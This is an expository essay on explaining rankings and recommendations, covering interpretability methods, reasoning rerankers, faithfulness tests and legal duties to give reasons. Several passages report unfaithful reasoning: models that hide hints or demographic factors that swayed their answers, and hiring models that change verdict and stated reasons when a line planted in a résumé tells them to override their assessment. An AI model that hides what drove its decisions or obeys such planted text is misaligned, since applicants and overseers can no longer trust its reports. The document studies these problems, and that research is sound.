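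Thirteen heads in the early and middle layers matched query words with identical or similar words in the document. Replacing their outputs with average values lowered the mean score of the documents with a repeated word from 5.1 to −4.4. Two later heads spread the matches for the rarest query words across the query, and four more collected the matches, mostly giving more weight to rare words. The network stores word rarity largely along one direction of its word embedding table. When Lu and colleagues edited a word's value along that direction, the scores of documents made up of that word mostly rose or fell as predicted.

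On data from 12 collections, the scores from a linear formula built from these parts had a median correlation of 0.84 with the network's scores, against 0.46 for BM25. The formula did less well at ordering documents, with a median NDCG of 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the network and 0.36 for random inputs. It therefore recovered only about half of the network's advantage over chance. Lu and colleagues did not study the layers between the attention layers, which may account for some of the remaining advantage.

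This circuit explains the model in general. Explaining a single ranking would require the values of all these parts for one query and two documents. In larger language models used for ranking, *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026) reports that relevance signals are unevenly spread over the layers, and *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) reports that the most useful heads can differ from query to query. A circuit that holds on average may therefore be wrong for a particular ranking.

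### Explaining one ranking

Single results are easier to explain for some search models because their final step is simple. These models convert the query and each document into embeddings and rank documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to break these embeddings into units and a language model to label each unit from the passages that activate it most. People who were shown a query, two passages and their labelled units correctly identified which passage the model had ranked higher in 90 to 94 percent of cases.

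In one group of pairs, the model had ranked an irrelevant passage above the relevant one, and people predicted its choice 92 percent of the time. Picking the better answer would have given the wrong prediction for these pairs, so the labels seem to convey something about the model itself. Readers might have predicted some of the model's other choices from the passages alone.

In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain a single score by the units that the query and the document share. To test the explanation, they remove the directions of the shared units from the document's embedding and recompute its similarity to the query. This lowered the average similarity on all seven datasets, while keeping only those directions raised it. Units that were active in the document but not in the query had the opposite effect.

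Korznikov and colleagues traced complete circuits for single predictions in their language model. Given a story in which hungry Jack goes looking for something, the model predicted the word "eat" with 98 percent probability. Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95 percent of that probability. Switching off only those eleven still left a fifth of it, so other neurons could partly support the prediction. For 14 of 15 further predictions, the team found circuits of at most 50 neurons, with a median of 12, that met the same standard. No comparable result seems to exist for a large ranking model, whose neurons have not been trained to specialise.

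### What the units leave out

A sparse autoencoder explains its imperfect reconstruction of an activation. Klenitskiy and colleagues replaced the original activation with this reconstruction and measured the effect on the film recommendations.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Active units | Variation reproduced | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original network) | – | – | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 96% | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 85% | 0.095 |
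| 0.3 | 9 | 68% | 0.087 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 34% | 0.058 |

They chose the setting with 102 active units, which made the units most interpretable, but a full explanation then has more entries than the 64 numbers it replaces. An explanation with nine units would be short enough to read but would miss a third of the variation. Park and colleagues' search model has the same problem. Its NDCG fell from 0.71 to 0.59 with 32 active units and to 0.66 with 128. Each unit was less coherent when more were active. A language model asked to find the one passage that did not belong with a unit succeeded 86 percent of the time with 32 units and 76 percent with 128.

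The omission matters most when two items are close. If a model compares an item's embedding $z$ with the query's embedding $q$ in the same way as X's search for posts, the item's score is exactly

$$q\cdot z=\sum_j h_j\,(q\cdot w_j)+q\cdot b'+q\cdot(z-\hat{z}),$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of unit $j$. The sum gives each unit's share of the score. The next term is the same for every item and cancels in a comparison, and the last is the part that the units don't explain. Suppose the units put one item ahead by 0.03 and the unexplained part puts the other ahead by 0.05. The model ranks the second item higher, and the labelled units would explain the opposite order. Anyone who explains a ranking in this way should therefore check that the gap between the units' totals exceeds the unexplained difference.

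A copy can be accurate and still consist of the wrong units. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in a model whose true directions they knew. Their sparse autoencoder had a normalised error of only 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest match was 0.47, where 1 means the same direction. A related method, which learns to reproduce how a layer turns its input into its output rather than only the output, reached 0.71.

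Kozaczuk and colleagues had better results with simulated shoppers, whose habits came from a known set of 75. In a transformer trained on these shoppers' purchases, a sparse autoencoder found 73 of the habits with a similarity of at least 0.7. However, they had constructed each shopper as a mixture of a few habits, which is the structure the method assumes.

### What the labels add

A label is somebody's interpretation of the cases in which a unit is active, and it can be too broad. The unit that Klenitskiy and colleagues matched with action films is inactive in 56 percent of cases that involve an action film. "Action" is the nearest genre, but a person who read it as the reason for a recommendation would think the unit is much broader than it is.

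The labeller can also add its own judgements. In the MovieLens tests by Kozaczuk and colleagues, a language model gave the label "Low-quality 1990s action blockbuster" to one of the units that best described people who watched *Jurassic Park*. The recommender had learned from the order of people's interactions with films, so the word "low-quality" came from the language model. Kozaczuk and colleagues note that these labels can only use the vocabulary shown to the language model, such as titles and categories.

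Cai and colleagues give an example where the labels go beyond the passage's own embedding. For a query about Marx's theory of profit, their explanation of a passage's score lists three shared units: capitalist employment, surplus value, and income distribution. Only the first is active in the passage's embedding. The other two appear after small networks estimate the embeddings of a summary of the passage or a list of questions it answers. The labels fit the text well, but the ranker never calculated those summaries. The removal test connects such units to the actual score, but it tests the set as a whole, so it can't confirm each label.

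### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with perfect access to a network, there may be more than one account of what it does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit.

Removing parts of a network in every possible way yielded 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were about 536 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logical steps, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with the neurons' values.

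They also worked in the other direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. They tested each algorithm by replacing the values of those neurons and checking whether it predicted what the network would do. Both algorithms predicted this perfectly, and there were 159 ways of locating them in the network. In larger tests on other logical functions, no network had exactly one reading of its circuits. The median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

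The first network for post A has a milder version of the problem. Three paths lower A's score: the detector $h$, the report and the near-duplicate text. The detector together with either of the other two is enough to keep A below B, so two minimal circuits reproduce A's place, just as A had two sufficient reasons. Only the full set of paths reproduces its score of 0.5.

Supporters of the mechanistic view reply that interventions narrow the choice. They do in this example, because forcing $h$ to 0 rules out the second network, which no query could do. On the film data, the controls in the popularity experiment also ruled out that any disturbance of the recommender would have spread recommendations as widely. But Méloux's two algorithms both passed an intervention test, so more than one answer can remain. Successful steering doesn't rule out alternatives either. Klenitskiy and colleagues found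 a second direction for science fiction by training a classifier on genre labels, and it steered the recommendations about as well as the unit did.

Stricter tests might exclude more candidates. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit is enough, because a difference of one neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different account. They think it is more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and include a reason for every part it leaves out. They also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. This would satisfy an engineer who wants fewer popular films in the lists, but it is less helpful to an author who wants to know which of two incompatible accounts describes what happened to a post.

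Nobody knows how far the problem extends to large rankers. Méloux and colleagues worked mainly with tiny networks, although they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. In their tests, larger networks had more explanations, but training one network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number. A model like X's is both very large and trained to predict dozens of actions, so these results don't indicate whether it would have more explanations or fewer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also leaves open whether circuits made of features are as ambiguous as circuits made of heads and layers.

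## The rationale as the reasons the model writes

Reading circuits and labelled units takes an expert, but a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can write its reasons in ordinary sentences. Developers now use such models to rank search results and screen job applicants. A language model that ranked post A might add, "New accounts that link to outside sites are often spam, so this post goes below B." A's author can understand this without a list of features, and can ask a follow-up question, such as whether removing the link would help. The sentence also names the combination of link and new account, whose effect Shapley's formula had to split between the two features.

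A technical argument also supports taking such reasons seriously. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the text before it. If the reasoning comes first, the model computes its decision from both the reasoning and the post. The reasoning can then help produce the ranking, which a post-hoc explanation cannot do.

This argument applies only to reasoning written before the decision. A model can also write a reason afterwards, when asked, and a separate system can write one without access to the ranking calculation. The author of post A might receive the same sentence in all three cases.

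### Reasoning before the ranking

A *reranker* improves the order of candidates returned by a faster search. Most rerankers output only scores or an order, but *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) describes a newer type, the reasoning reranker, which writes intermediate steps first. Rank1, for example, writes its steps before giving a document a relevance score. Its developers trained it to imitate the reasoning of larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. Imitation teaches a model what good reasoning looks like, but the smaller model may still arrive at its scores in some other way.

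*Re$^3$Rank* (2026) connects the reasoning to the scores more directly. A generator reads the question and the candidates and writes its reasoning, including intermediate facts the question leaves out. A scorer then reads all of this and computes each candidate's score from the attention between the reasoning and that candidate. The system never writes the ranking as a list, which is slow and can distort the model's internal judgments. Its three versions outperformed 11 other rerankers on nine benchmarks.

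In this design the reasoning certainly enters the score, but it may not do so through what it means to a human reader. The generator and the scorer train together for ranking quality, so the generator could learn phrases that steer the scorer's attention for reasons no reader would guess. Select-And-Rank had the same weakness when its selector and ranker trained together. According to *LARF* (2026), other recent rerankers use reinforcement learning to reward reasoning for good outcomes or preferred rankings. When the ranking is right, such a reward does not penalise a stated reason that had nothing to do with it.

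Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its decision by changing that reasoning. Suppose a language model has post A's scoring rule in its instructions and writes "10 − 4 − 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which is less than 4" before it ranks A below B. A researcher changes the total to 5.5 and lets the model continue. If A now comes first, the ranking depended on the written total. If A stays below B, the model reached the order some other way and the written total did not affect it.

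*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) runs tests of this kind, inserting errors into the reasoning and measuring how the text that follows changes. It reports that how much the reasoning matters depends on the difficulty of the task. This fits an argument that Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues take from earlier work in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), that a model needs written reasoning only when a task is too complex to do without it. A large model can probably compare two short posts without writing anything down, so we can't assume that the reasoning was necessary for rankings like A and B. Arcuschin and colleagues add that even necessary reasoning may not contain everything the model used.

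### A reason given on request

When someone asks for a reason after the decision, the model writes a new text based on the post, the ranking and the question. It may draw on what it computed while ranking, but it could also write whatever would normally justify such a result. A reader cannot tell from the text which it did.

A model's justification can change when its decision does not, even if the model gives both together. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compared language models' hiring decisions, and the reasons they gave, with the evidence in the résumés. In some tests, a company employee or a line in the résumé itself asked the model to override its assessment. One such request turned a rejection into a place on the shortlist and changed the model's finding on the required qualifications from "not met" to "met", although the résumé was the same. In another case the decision stayed the same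 but the reasons changed, so the applicant would get a different explanation because of a message that had no bearing on their qualifications.

### Explanations written without the ranker

Generating an explanation for every recommendation as it is made is slow and expensive. In *Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection*, a 2026 study from Amazon Web Services, Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani avoid this by having two language models write 40 possible explanations in advance for each pair of a user and a local business. When the system needs an explanation, a small model compares 30 features of each text, such as its relevance and the prompt that produced it, and picks one in under a millisecond.

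The selector learns to prefer texts with a high BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of a text's words with those of a reference explanation from the dataset. On 2,958 test pairs, the best selector picked texts with an average score of 0.50, compared with 0.47 and 0.48 for two alternatives.

None of these steps uses the recommender. Suppose one recommender suggests a café because the user's friends go there, and another suggests it because it is new and needs visitors. The 40 texts, the selected text and its BERTScore would be identical in both cases, so the score cannot measure faithfulness to either recommender.

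BERTScore is also a loose measure of meaning. *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about a hotel guest who loved the spacious rooms and the beautiful city view. A scrambled version with beautiful rooms and a spacious view scores 0.94 against the original. Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani trained a text generator with BERTScore as its reward, and within a few hundred steps it was repeating "user enjoys", a phrase that is common in the reference texts. They acknowledge that the measure misses factual errors, and they make no claim about how people perceive the quality of the texts. The texts may still be good for business. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) notes that explanations can persuade users to accept a recommendation even when they are not factual.

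### Text built from attributions or counterfactuals

Sani and colleagues attribute the problem to the field's habit of training systems to write something like a user's review and calling the result an explanation. A review expresses a customer's opinion and doesn't record the recommender's reasons. One system trained this way explained a film recommendation with "i 'm not going to give this movie away".

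Their own system, FIRE, bases its explanations on the recommender's predictions. A language model first extracts users' needs and items' features from past reviews, and a clustering program groups them into categories such as a wish for good service. A set of decision trees uses these categories to predict whether a user will feel positive, neutral or negative about an item. SHAP then finds the categories that contributed most to that prediction, and a language model turns them into a sentence, such as one telling the user that a hotel has a good gym and that exercise is important to them. The recommender is competitive, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.73 for hotels, 0.72 for films and 0.65 for restaurants, compared with 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63 for the best rivals.

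FIRE's text is only as good as the attribution it is based on. Post A's main reason changed with the baseline, and a reader of FIRE's text would not know that someone had chosen a baseline. There is also little evidence that the text is faithful. Sani and colleagues checked whether its tone matched the predicted rating, and whether it mentioned the same needs and features as the user's actual review. The second check compares the explanation with a review, which is the standard they had rejected. Neither check tests whether removing the named feature changes the prediction.

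Islam and Zhao (2025), in *How Reliable are LLMs for Reasoning on the Re-ranking task?*, apply the same idea to search. They trained language models to score environmental datasets for scientists' queries, used SHAP to find the ten most important tokens in a result, and had GPT-4o write an explanation from them. But their prompt also contained the query and the full text of the result, so GPT-4o could have written a convincing explanation from those alone, even if the ten tokens were wrong. One could check this by giving GPT-4o the attributions from a different result and seeing whether the explanation changes.

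A counterfactual is a safer starting point because one run of the recommender can test the resulting claim. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) uses language models to summarise the changes to a user's history that would have altered a recommendation. The summaries mostly stayed true to those changes, and further training made them more accurate in nearly all settings.

### Hints that change the answer

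Researchers can test the reasons a model writes by asking it a question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and an honest account of the reasoning should mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this approach to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. They biased prompts by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority, and found that models followed the bias without mentioning it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two models that write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, its reasoning still mentioned them less than 2 percent of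 the time. Rerankers trained with rewards for good outcomes may likewise give reasoning that omits what influenced their rankings.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with published parameters, using 498 exam questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning in each of these runs relied openly on the hint. The share ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with an average of 69.7 percent, and larger models did not do consistently better. It also depended on the kind of hint:

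| The hint presented the wrong answer as | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| the model's own earlier answer | 35.5% |
| the opinion of a Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| the answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| the answer the grading program expects | 77.7% |
| the contents of an answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

These rates are higher than Chen's, but they don't show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies and scored 39 percent in Chen's and 74.8 percent in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model. The rates also depend heavily on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3 percent with Claude as the judge and 98.9 percent with a procedure that searched for keywords first and passed only unclear cases to a panel of models.

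Young also searched for keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer, which is what users normally read. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of cases and the answer in about 28.6 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Keywords are a crude measure, and a short answer has less room for mentions, but the gap appeared in all 12 models. A company that keeps the reasoning and shows people only the answer may therefore be withholding the more faithful text.

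These results are compatible with the argument of Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, that written reasoning can help people monitor a model even when it does not exactly match the computation. Someone who supervises thousands of decisions will catch many problems by reading reasoning that is faithful 70 percent of the time. Such reasoning is less useful to the person who wrote a single post, for the reason Rudin gave against explanations that are right only most of the time.

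### Unmentioned factors in hiring and lending

Arcuschin and colleagues study three tasks that are closer to ranking than exam questions with planted hints are. In these tasks, a model decides whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. The researchers had a language model read 30 of the applications for each task and propose factors that might matter, instead of choosing the factors in advance. For each factor, the language model then wrote two versions of every application, one with the factor and one without it.

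If a factor had no influence, chance would flip about as many decisions in one direction as in the other. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore looked for factors with significantly more flips in one direction than in the other. They called such a factor *unverbalized* if the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30 percent of the flipped cases. Even a remark that the factor was irrelevant counted as citing it.

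Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as outweighed by other strengths in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but the model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed. The debts may well have contributed to the rejection, but they cannot explain why one application was rejected and the other approved, because both had the same debts.

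All seven models in the study were influenced by factors they didn't state in their reasoning. In hiring, five favoured women and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans, typically by 3 to 5 points. Two models favoured loan applications in a formal tone. Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest unstated factors, partly because its reasoning openly discussed applicants' demographics, but some of those demographics still influenced it.

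To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret instructions to favour certain factors, and the method detected 85 percent of them. It works less well for explaining a single decision. Each model answered only once per version, so any one flip could be chance, and the evidence comes from the totals. The rewritten applications can also differ in more than the intended factor, and the team discarded 42 percent of the proposed factors because of this risk. The models, all from 2025, judged one applicant at a time. No one seems to have published an experiment that plants a cause in a list of candidates and checks whether a reasoning reranker's text mentions it.

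Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. An earlier study using the same résumés found larger effects of gender and race, 6 to 12 points, and found that written reasoning reduces them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) therefore tests résumé screening with and without a request for two or three sentences of explanation before the verdict. If a company screens applicants without asking the model for reasoning, then reruns it with reasoning to explain a rejection, the explanation may be for a decision that the first run did not make.

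### Training models to describe themselves

If models don't report their reasons accurately by default, training might teach them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about a target model, and used experiments on that model to determine the correct answers. The questions were about what activates a given direction in the network, what would happen if part of an activation changed, and how removing certain words would change the target model's answer.

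For the first kind of question, a judge rated descriptions of the target, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 to 100. A trained copy of the target scored 76, while a different model of similar size, Qwen3-8B, scored 70. The target scored 40 when asked to describe its own directions without such training. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own computation. But a closely related model, Llama-3-8B, scored 77, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internals rather than from being the same model.

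Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, train a model to answer one question: if a given part of the input were removed, how would your answer change? They find the correct answers by removing the part and running the original model again. Training then minimises the average of

$$-\log p(e\mid q)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x)\bigr).$$

Here $p$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $p_0$ those of the original. The first term is small when the model answers the question $q$ with the correct explanation $e$. The second term penalises changes in the probabilities of the model's answers $y$ to ordinary inputs $x$. KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities.

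The model's behaviour still shifts a little during training, so some of the explanations it learns from go out of date. These provide a good test of whether the model merely memorised the explanations, because it would then describe its old behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour in 79 percent of cases for exam questions with hints, 82 percent for moral judgments of people's stories, and 63 percent for refusals of requests. Without the second term, explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

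Guo and colleagues also replaced activations inside the model. Replacements that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the second term. This suggests that the trained model produces its explanations partly with the same computation that produces its answers, as supporters of written reasons had hoped.

However, the question specifies which part to remove. For post A, it would be "If the link were removed, would A rank above B?" Anyone who can ask the model this can also delete the link and run the model again, which takes about the same effort and makes the answer certain. Self-explanation would be more useful if a model could identify the decisive part of a long input unprompted. Neither study tested this on rankings.

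### Decisions without reasons

Some researchers try to make written reasons more faithful, but a new kind of product leaves them out. On 15 September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe AI launched Jev, a *decision model* that answers a developer's question with a choice, a score or the probability of a yes. According to *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026), TypeSafe's reason is that software has to make many small decisions quickly and should not spend computing power on explaining each one in detail.

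OpenAI opened a similar service, the Decisions API, to all customers on 22 October. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026), it is up to ten times faster than ordinary use of the same model, GPT-6 Luna, and answers up to 400 questions per request. UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers* reports that delays in some tasks fell from 1–3 seconds to under 0.2 seconds. Search engines also need to respond quickly, and *LARF* lists fast serving without written reasoning among the needs that earlier methods neglected.

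Rao (2026), in *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers*, objects that these models leave no trace of how they reached a decision. The probability doesn't show this either. If a decision model gave post A a 0.9 chance of being spam, A's author would know how confident the model was, but not whether the link or the report had led to that number. The company could ask a slower language model to write a reason, but that would be another text by a system that took no part in the decision.

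A fast, cheap model is at least easy to test. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens, so if each version of post A, with its instructions, took up 1,000 tokens, scoring all 16 combinations of its four features would cost about a sixth of a cent. If B's score stayed fixed and each rewritten post differed only in the intended features, the company could use those 16 scores to find every smallest change that would move A above B and every sufficient reason for A's place below B.

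## The rationale as the institution's justification

Post A's author may know every smallest change that would lift the post above B and still ask why a link from a new account should lower its score by 4 points. Running the model again won't answer this, because the author is asking whether the company was right to choose that rule, or to let a model learn it.

Some lawyers and philosophers therefore hold that a rationale must come from the institution that decides. A *justification* is a reason that shows a decision to be permissible or right, rather than what caused it. To justify A's place, the platform has to state which standard it applied and why it was allowed to apply it. It might write, "We rank posts with outside links lower if the account is under 30 days old, because most such posts are spam, and our terms of service announce this." The author can then dispute the claim about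 spam or point out that the terms contain no such rule. A Shapley share of 2 points for the new account gives the author no basis for either objection.

### A true cause can be a poor reason

Suppose a lender's model lowers an applicant's credit score because the application came from a particular web browser, and the lender admits it. A test confirms that the same application sent from another browser gets the loan. This explanation is faithful, and the applicant can act on it within a minute, but it fails as a justification because browser choice seems to have nothing to do with whether someone should get credit.

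The lender might reply that people who use this browser default more often. That would show that the model predicts well, but the lender must also be entitled to use the prediction. This would be difficult to establish in the EU, because a consumer's browser is hardly the kind of information that lenders are required to use. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) cites a rule in the new Consumer Credit Directive that requires lenders to base credit checks on relevant information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances.

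Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give a similar example. An algorithm that anyone can follow allocates donated organs by accepted medical factors, but cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. People who understood this algorithm would trust it less. They add that trust doesn't require understanding, since people take paracetamol, although nobody fully knows how it works, because they trust the trials and the agencies that approved it.

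But the sports car example also supports the other side. Without a true account of the causes, patients would never find out about the car, and the hospital could defend every decision by citing the accepted factors.

Philosophers call the reason that moves someone to act a *motivating* reason, and a reason that counts in favour of the act a *normative* one. In an example from Babic and colleagues, John gives blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. This reason explains his donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

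Górski likewise distinguishes how people reach a conclusion from how they defend it. A court's judgment has to set out facts, law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects it to record the judge's mood or neural activity. A Polish court that relies on an expert cannot give the expert's opinion as its only reason, and Górski thinks the same should hold for a bank that relies on a credit score. By that standard, "the model gave A a lower score" does not justify A's place in the ranking.

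### The clerk who looks for a pattern

Two of the same writers, Babic and Cohen, had earlier argued in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (2023) that post-hoc explanation is presented as giving motivating reasons but gives something else. They imagine a prisoner who asks a judge's clerk why the judge refused parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner has no diploma, so the clerk gives that as the reason.

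The clerk might also have noticed that everyone who got parole wore a blue T-shirt. Both patterns fit the decisions, and the clerk has no evidence that either influenced the judge. The diploma is more misleading because it sounds like a proper reason, so the prisoner may spend a year studying for one.

Babic and Cohen think that LIME and SHAP work like this clerk, and call their explanations "insincere-by-design". They illustrate this with an invented law school that admits students by test score and college grades. A neural network draws a curved boundary between the applicants it accepts and those it rejects, and the school explains each decision with a straight line that approximates the curve near that applicant. The line is wrong far from that point. According to one such line, an applicant with a test score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4. Because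 the school can draw a different line for each applicant, two rejected applicants who compare their explanations may find that each would have got in under the other's line.

The argument works well against simple formulas that institutions present as the rule they applied. Like Rudin's objection to imitations, it works less well against counterfactuals. A platform can rerun its model with one fact changed, whereas the clerk can only study old decisions because nobody can make the judge decide the case again that way.

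A platform can also be sincere when it gives different people different reasons. In the same model, a link lowers post A's score by 4 points but doesn't lower the score of a post from an old account, so the platform can truthfully tell the two authors different things about links. It would mislead people only if it implied to A's author that links lower every post's rank.

### Any legitimate reason, or the real one?

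One could also accept that post-hoc explanations miss the real reasons and deny that this matters. In *Explanation and justification* (2021), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that people affected by a decision mostly want to know whether it was fair and followed the rules, not what happens inside a model. If a loan officer refused an application while in a brain scanner, the scan might correctly show that a certain brain region was instrumental in the refusal, but activity in that region would be neither a good nor a bad reason for refusing.

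"We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is a valid justification under the rules of the market. Refusing because of the applicant's race, because the applicant hadn't bribed the loan officer, or because a random number generator had picked somebody else would not be valid. Hadfield concludes that research on explainable AI gives people too much, by describing a calculation that means nothing to them, and too little, by not connecting that calculation to the rules for making such decisions.

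Babic and Cohen take her to mean that a bank may cite any legitimate reason that is true of the applicant, such as a low income, even if the model rejected the application for another reason. Her essay is stricter. She writes that people want to know that the decision "did not turn on illegitimate factors", and nobody can assure them of this without knowing something about what caused the decision.

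Babic and Cohen have two good arguments against the looser view. The first is that people use reasons to plan. They describe two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of thick cloud but says the gap between them had grown too large, the second pilot will not slow down at the next cloud and may hit the leader. Both reasons would have justified slowing down, but only the real one lets the second pilot predict what the leader will do.

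The second concerns pretexts. A judge might give black defendants longer sentences and always cite their lack of remorse, but never count a lack of remorse against white defendants. Each sentence would have an acceptable reason, and the discrimination would appear only when someone compared the cases. Similarly, a platform could push down posts that criticise it in its ranking, and cite a report or near-duplicate text each time. Every notice would state a true fact and a legitimate rule, while other posts with the same faults kept their places. To be worth anything, a justification therefore has to include the claim that the institution applied the same standard to everyone, and testing that claim requires evidence about causes.

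A possible reply is that the law tolerates judges who give reasons other than their real ones. Babic and Cohen answer that it has to, because judges may not know their own motives. A readable model doesn't have this limitation, so institutions that use one can state the actual reasons. Babic and Cohen would not require readable models everywhere, but they would make them the default and consider banning opaque ones for uses such as organ allocation and criminal justice.

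### Justifying a place in a queue

In 2026, Babic and colleagues still held that post-hoc explanations fail, but they accepted that readable models cannot replace the largest ones. They argue that motivating reasons cannot be obtained for the largest models, so people should ask for normative reasons instead. They take the appeal court as their example, since it reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and does not normally investigate what moved the judge to give them.

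They apply this to an algorithm that ranks patients waiting for a kidney. It has put a patient called Tom low in the queue, and he wants to know why. A justification would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of healthy life with those of the other patients. It would also respect absolute limits, such as never counting race or religion. Tom's place can be right only in relation to everyone else's, so the justification has to cover the whole list as well as his position in it.

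Babic and colleagues then add details that make the example harder. The queue has 100 patients. Places 1 to 50 go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and places 51 to 100 to black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom is black and holds place 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this, unless perhaps the hospital had drawn lots. Yet treating the sickest first would produce exactly this division, and they discuss such a rule themselves for a flu outbreak. Whether the queue is defensible can therefore depend on the standard applied. They accept that justifications are typically not unique and leave open whether to judge the procedure, the outcome or both.

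Gillis and Simons also want justification to guide the governance of algorithms, and would shift attention from individuals to the accountability of whole systems. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* similarly recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. These proposals would catch the judge who uses a pretext, which can't be detected from any single case. They would help Tom less, because a queue can be fair overall while his own record contains the wrong blood type. To discover that error, he needs to know which facts about him the hospital used.

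Researchers also disagree about who should write a justification. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automating it, because data cannot determine which moral principle should take priority. Górski thinks a language model could in principle draft one from the facts of a case and the output of technical explanation methods, if a layer of expert rules for common credit cases kept it from inventing things. This approach might make the text more accurate, but someone at the bank would still have to take responsibility for the standard it cites.

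### What the law makes institutions disclose

Several laws already require institutions to give reasons, and they combine cause and justification in different proportions.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the institution must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
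| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with such effects that rely on certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit law (Regulation B) | Refusals of credit and similar adverse actions | The specific principal reasons |
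| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Restrictions on content that is illegal or breaks a platform's terms | The facts and the rule behind this restriction |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Recommendations in general | The main parameters, in the platform's terms |

The leading European case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the operator refused because CK had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. She asked how the agency had assessed her, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice.

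On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to a summary by IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court accepted that a company might do this by showing how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

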